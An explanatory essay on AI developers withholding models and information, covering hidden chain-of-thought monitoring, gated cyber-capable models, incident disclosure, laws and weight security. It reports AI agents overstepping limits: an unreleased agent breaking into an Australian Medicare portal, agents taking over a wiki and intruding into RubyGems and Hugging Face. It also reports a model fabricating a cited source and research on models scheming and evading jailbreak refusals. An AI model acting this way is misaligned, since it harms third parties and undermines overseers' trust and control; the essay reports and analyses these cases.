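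OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three reasons for hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the company's wish to monitor the model. It explained only the last at any length. If the chain of thought is honest and readable, a developer can search it for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This requires letting the model write freely, because a model trained to keep its reasoning polite might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain of thought to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show users text that might contain anything.

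That is a good argument for leaving the reasoning untrained, but a weaker one for hiding it from everybody, since OpenAI could have shown the raw text to outside researchers. Competition was probably much of the remaining reason for hiding it, because a rival could have trained a model on o1's reasoning, as DeepSeek later did with R1's.

In hindsight, OpenAI looks more sincere in having made the monitoring argument. In 2024 it wrote only that it might wish to monitor the reasoning in future. By September 2026 it was deploying its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised.

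Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that OpenAI bills developers for reasoning they can't see. Developers can't check whether the model needed all of that reasoning, or whether the summary of it is accurate.

### Models for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026), Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

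Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Amazon Web Services, which hosted Claude Mythos Preview for approved organisations, said in its notice *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got access first. In a statement quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted its users to deploy models of the same class safely.

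Anthropic soon found a way to do that. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that the company sells under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos, with those abilities available. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, so the safeguards seem to reduce performance very little for most customers. By late November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for the less restricted version.

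Anthropic did not always control who could use Mythos 5. The model became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the United States government approved the move and lifted export controls on the model.

OpenAI restricted Astra's abilities in a similar way. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It said it published this because the public and security researchers ought to know. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

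A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In further tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file,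 and another that gave an ordinary user complete control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released Astra to the public that month but trained it to refuse such requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into disallowed hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. Because some attempts still succeeded against Astra itself, OpenAI also runs separate classifiers and watches accounts it considers risky. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and expected the safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work in the meantime.

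### A stronger case than GPT-2's

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Readers believed selected articles, no serious misuse found | Found and exploited flaws in existing software | Built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Outside testing | Four academic partners, mainly after the announcement | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Glasswing members | Outside testers working with OpenAI |
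| What the public got first | Weights of the smallest version | A long system card | The model, with advanced hacking refused |
| Plans for wider release | No promise at first, full weights after nine months | Not this model, but others of its class | Hacking functions for more defenders |

The evidence of danger was much better in 2026. In 2019 OpenAI had to guess whether convincing text would help propagandists, but a security expert can run an attack and see whether it works. The delay also had a clearer purpose, since programmers can repair a browser, and OpenAI was reporting Astra's two new flaws to the software's maintainers.

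Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and a reputation for being dangerously capable may help sales. Outsiders also can't examine an unrepaired flaw without creating the risk the company is trying to avoid. Both companies' own scores are therefore less persuasive than AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

The companies also kept more control than OpenAI had in 2019, because they did not release the weights of their 2026 models. This control lasts only until someone else releases the weights of an equally capable model. Open models are perhaps four to seven months behind, so defenders have to work quickly.

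### Unreleased models at work

OpenAI has revealed what several models could do before the public could use them. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge based on research-level mathematics, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May it announced that an unreleased model it had been evaluating had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

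OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presented ten more results from an internal version of Astra, weeks before the model's release. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices customers paid for Sol, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions an unreleased research model among the systems behind similar results at other companies.

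On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

OpenAI disclosed these results but withheld the model, its weights and its training method. Mathematicians lose less from this than other scientists would, because they can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But they can't tell how capable the model is. OpenAI called its ten August results a selection, and outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve.

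OpenAI says it uses unreleased models this way because it tests them on open research problems during development. Some internal use is unavoidable, since a developer has to run a model to check whether it is safe to release. But internal use can cause harm even when the public has no access. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that a model with strong hacking abilities could cause damage during development even if no malicious person was using it. An unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into an Australian government website.

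### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got past the site's defences, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

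OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

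OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done. For the other 29, it knew but did not tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September and called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable.

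OpenAI later accepted that it could have sent a warning while it investigated. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting.

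The Australian government wasn't eager for publicity either. Documents it released on 23 November show that the security chief at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the incident unless both sides consented. His staff were still checking how far the agent had got, which was a fair reason to wait. But the exchange shows that telling a government about an incident doesn't guarantee that the public will hear of it soon.

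OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. The company did not consider the episode a security incident and said it resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

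### System cards, testers and incident reports

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. In 2026 OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability itself as Critical, then judged separately that the safeguards were good enough for release. The two ratings measure different things, but because OpenAI published both rules, readers can see that its test for release changed.

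A developer can publish this information without offering the model for general use. Anthropic issued a 244-page card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not sell commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Outside evaluators can check what developers write about themselves, but they depend on the developers for access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested the o1 models before their release and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, reported that o1-preview could do simple scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal its users hadn't intended. Apollo's prompts encouraged this, so the result did not show that the model would scheme often.

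Evaluators may soon get better access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps towards slowing the field. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators working inside a company could examine models that it never releases. Their independence will depend on who pays them and whether they may publish unwelcome findings.

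OpenAI also changed how it reports incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports of six cases of models behaving in ways it had not intended. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often saved up several cases for one report or held them for a new model's system card.

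Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that affect someone outside the company go on a slower track, for security reasons. That may explain why OpenAI left the Medicare incident out of its first six reports, although it had known about the incident for over a month. A separate timetable makes sense while a victim's website is still vulnerable. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which cases qualify.

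### What the laws require

The disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act began on 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models, including language models, and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. A developer must publish a summary of its training data and give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what it can do. If the EU's AI Office asks, the developer must also hand over technical documentation, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, and the computing and energy used to train it. These details are much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

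The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for serious risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

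California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and manage dangers from using models internally. When they release a model to outsiders, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

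New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish similar frameworks and model reports, register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and report incidents sooner than California requires.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
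| Applies from | August 2025 (new models) | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Public gets | Summary of training data | Safety framework, report on each released model | Safety framework, report on each released model |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

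Much of this information can stay confidential. European authorities must protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. Californian developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security before publishing, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk sent to the state are exempt from its public records law.

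These laws would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the Medicare incident sooner. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads health statistics without permission doesn't obviously qualify. If it had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have passed on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days it took OpenAI to notice the incident.

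The thresholds also leave gaps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took less computing to train than either the European or the Californian threshold. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the danger. Australia, where the Medicare case has strengthened support for regulation, plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### How well developers protect their secrets

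Withholding a dangerous model protects the public only if nobody steals it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, described 38 ways to attack a developer, from stealing passwords to bribing employees, and defined five levels of security. A developer at level one can stop amateurs, one at level three can stop criminal gangs and many dishonest insiders, and one at level five could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought reaching level five would take years of work and probably help from national security agencies.

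They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them, and limiting how the computers that store them connect to other systems. Their study provides a standard but does not grade individual companies, and developers have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Outsiders therefore know little about how secure any particular model is.

Thieves have obtained some research. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The *New York Times* reported the theft more than a year later. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets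 about Google's AI chips and data centres. Neither case involved the weights of a leading model, but the hacker and Ding both took the kind of information these companies had stopped publishing.

Developers now also have to protect their systems from their own models. A model that can find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system may be running on the same company network that stores its weights. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs until late August.

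### The case against secret progress

Some critics consider secret progress itself a danger. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research were concerned about companies that use their best models internally for AI research. If these models make the next ones much better, progress could speed up before anyone outside the company knows. The company might then lose control of a system that outsiders had no chance to examine, or keep control and quietly gain enough power to threaten democratic government.

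Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that in a secret project, a small group decides whether a very powerful AI is safe, perhaps in a hurry and under pressure from their managers. Most of the scientists who could find the group's mistakes don't know there is anything to check.

The Medicare incident gives this worry some support. An unreleased agent harmed an organisation that had no reason to expect it, and the developer overlooked the break-in for nearly two months. However, it was an ordinary security failure that did limited damage, and it is no evidence that AI research is about to accelerate beyond anyone's control.

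The main reply is that announcing a breakthrough may drive competitors to work faster. Publicity about GPT-3 seems to have had that effect, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capabilities makes a close race more dangerous. Kokotajlo once found this persuasive, but he came to think that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn of a secret American project even if the American public did not. He may well be right about spying, because a determined state is hard to keep out. His claim about racing is less certain, since a laboratory that already works hard might still cut its safety tests if it learned that it had fallen behind.

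A developer could also tell only regulators or evaluators about its internal models. This would give competitors little to react to, and California already requires something similar. But the state receives summaries of the developer's own assessments, and its officials may not be able to tell what is missing. Outside scientists might notice, but they don't see the summaries.

Public disclosure need not include the model or its training method. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview showed competitors that such a model was possible and reported its test scores, but did not include the weights. Anthropic published the card when it offered the model to selected partners. None of the three laws requires such a public report on a model that never leaves the company.
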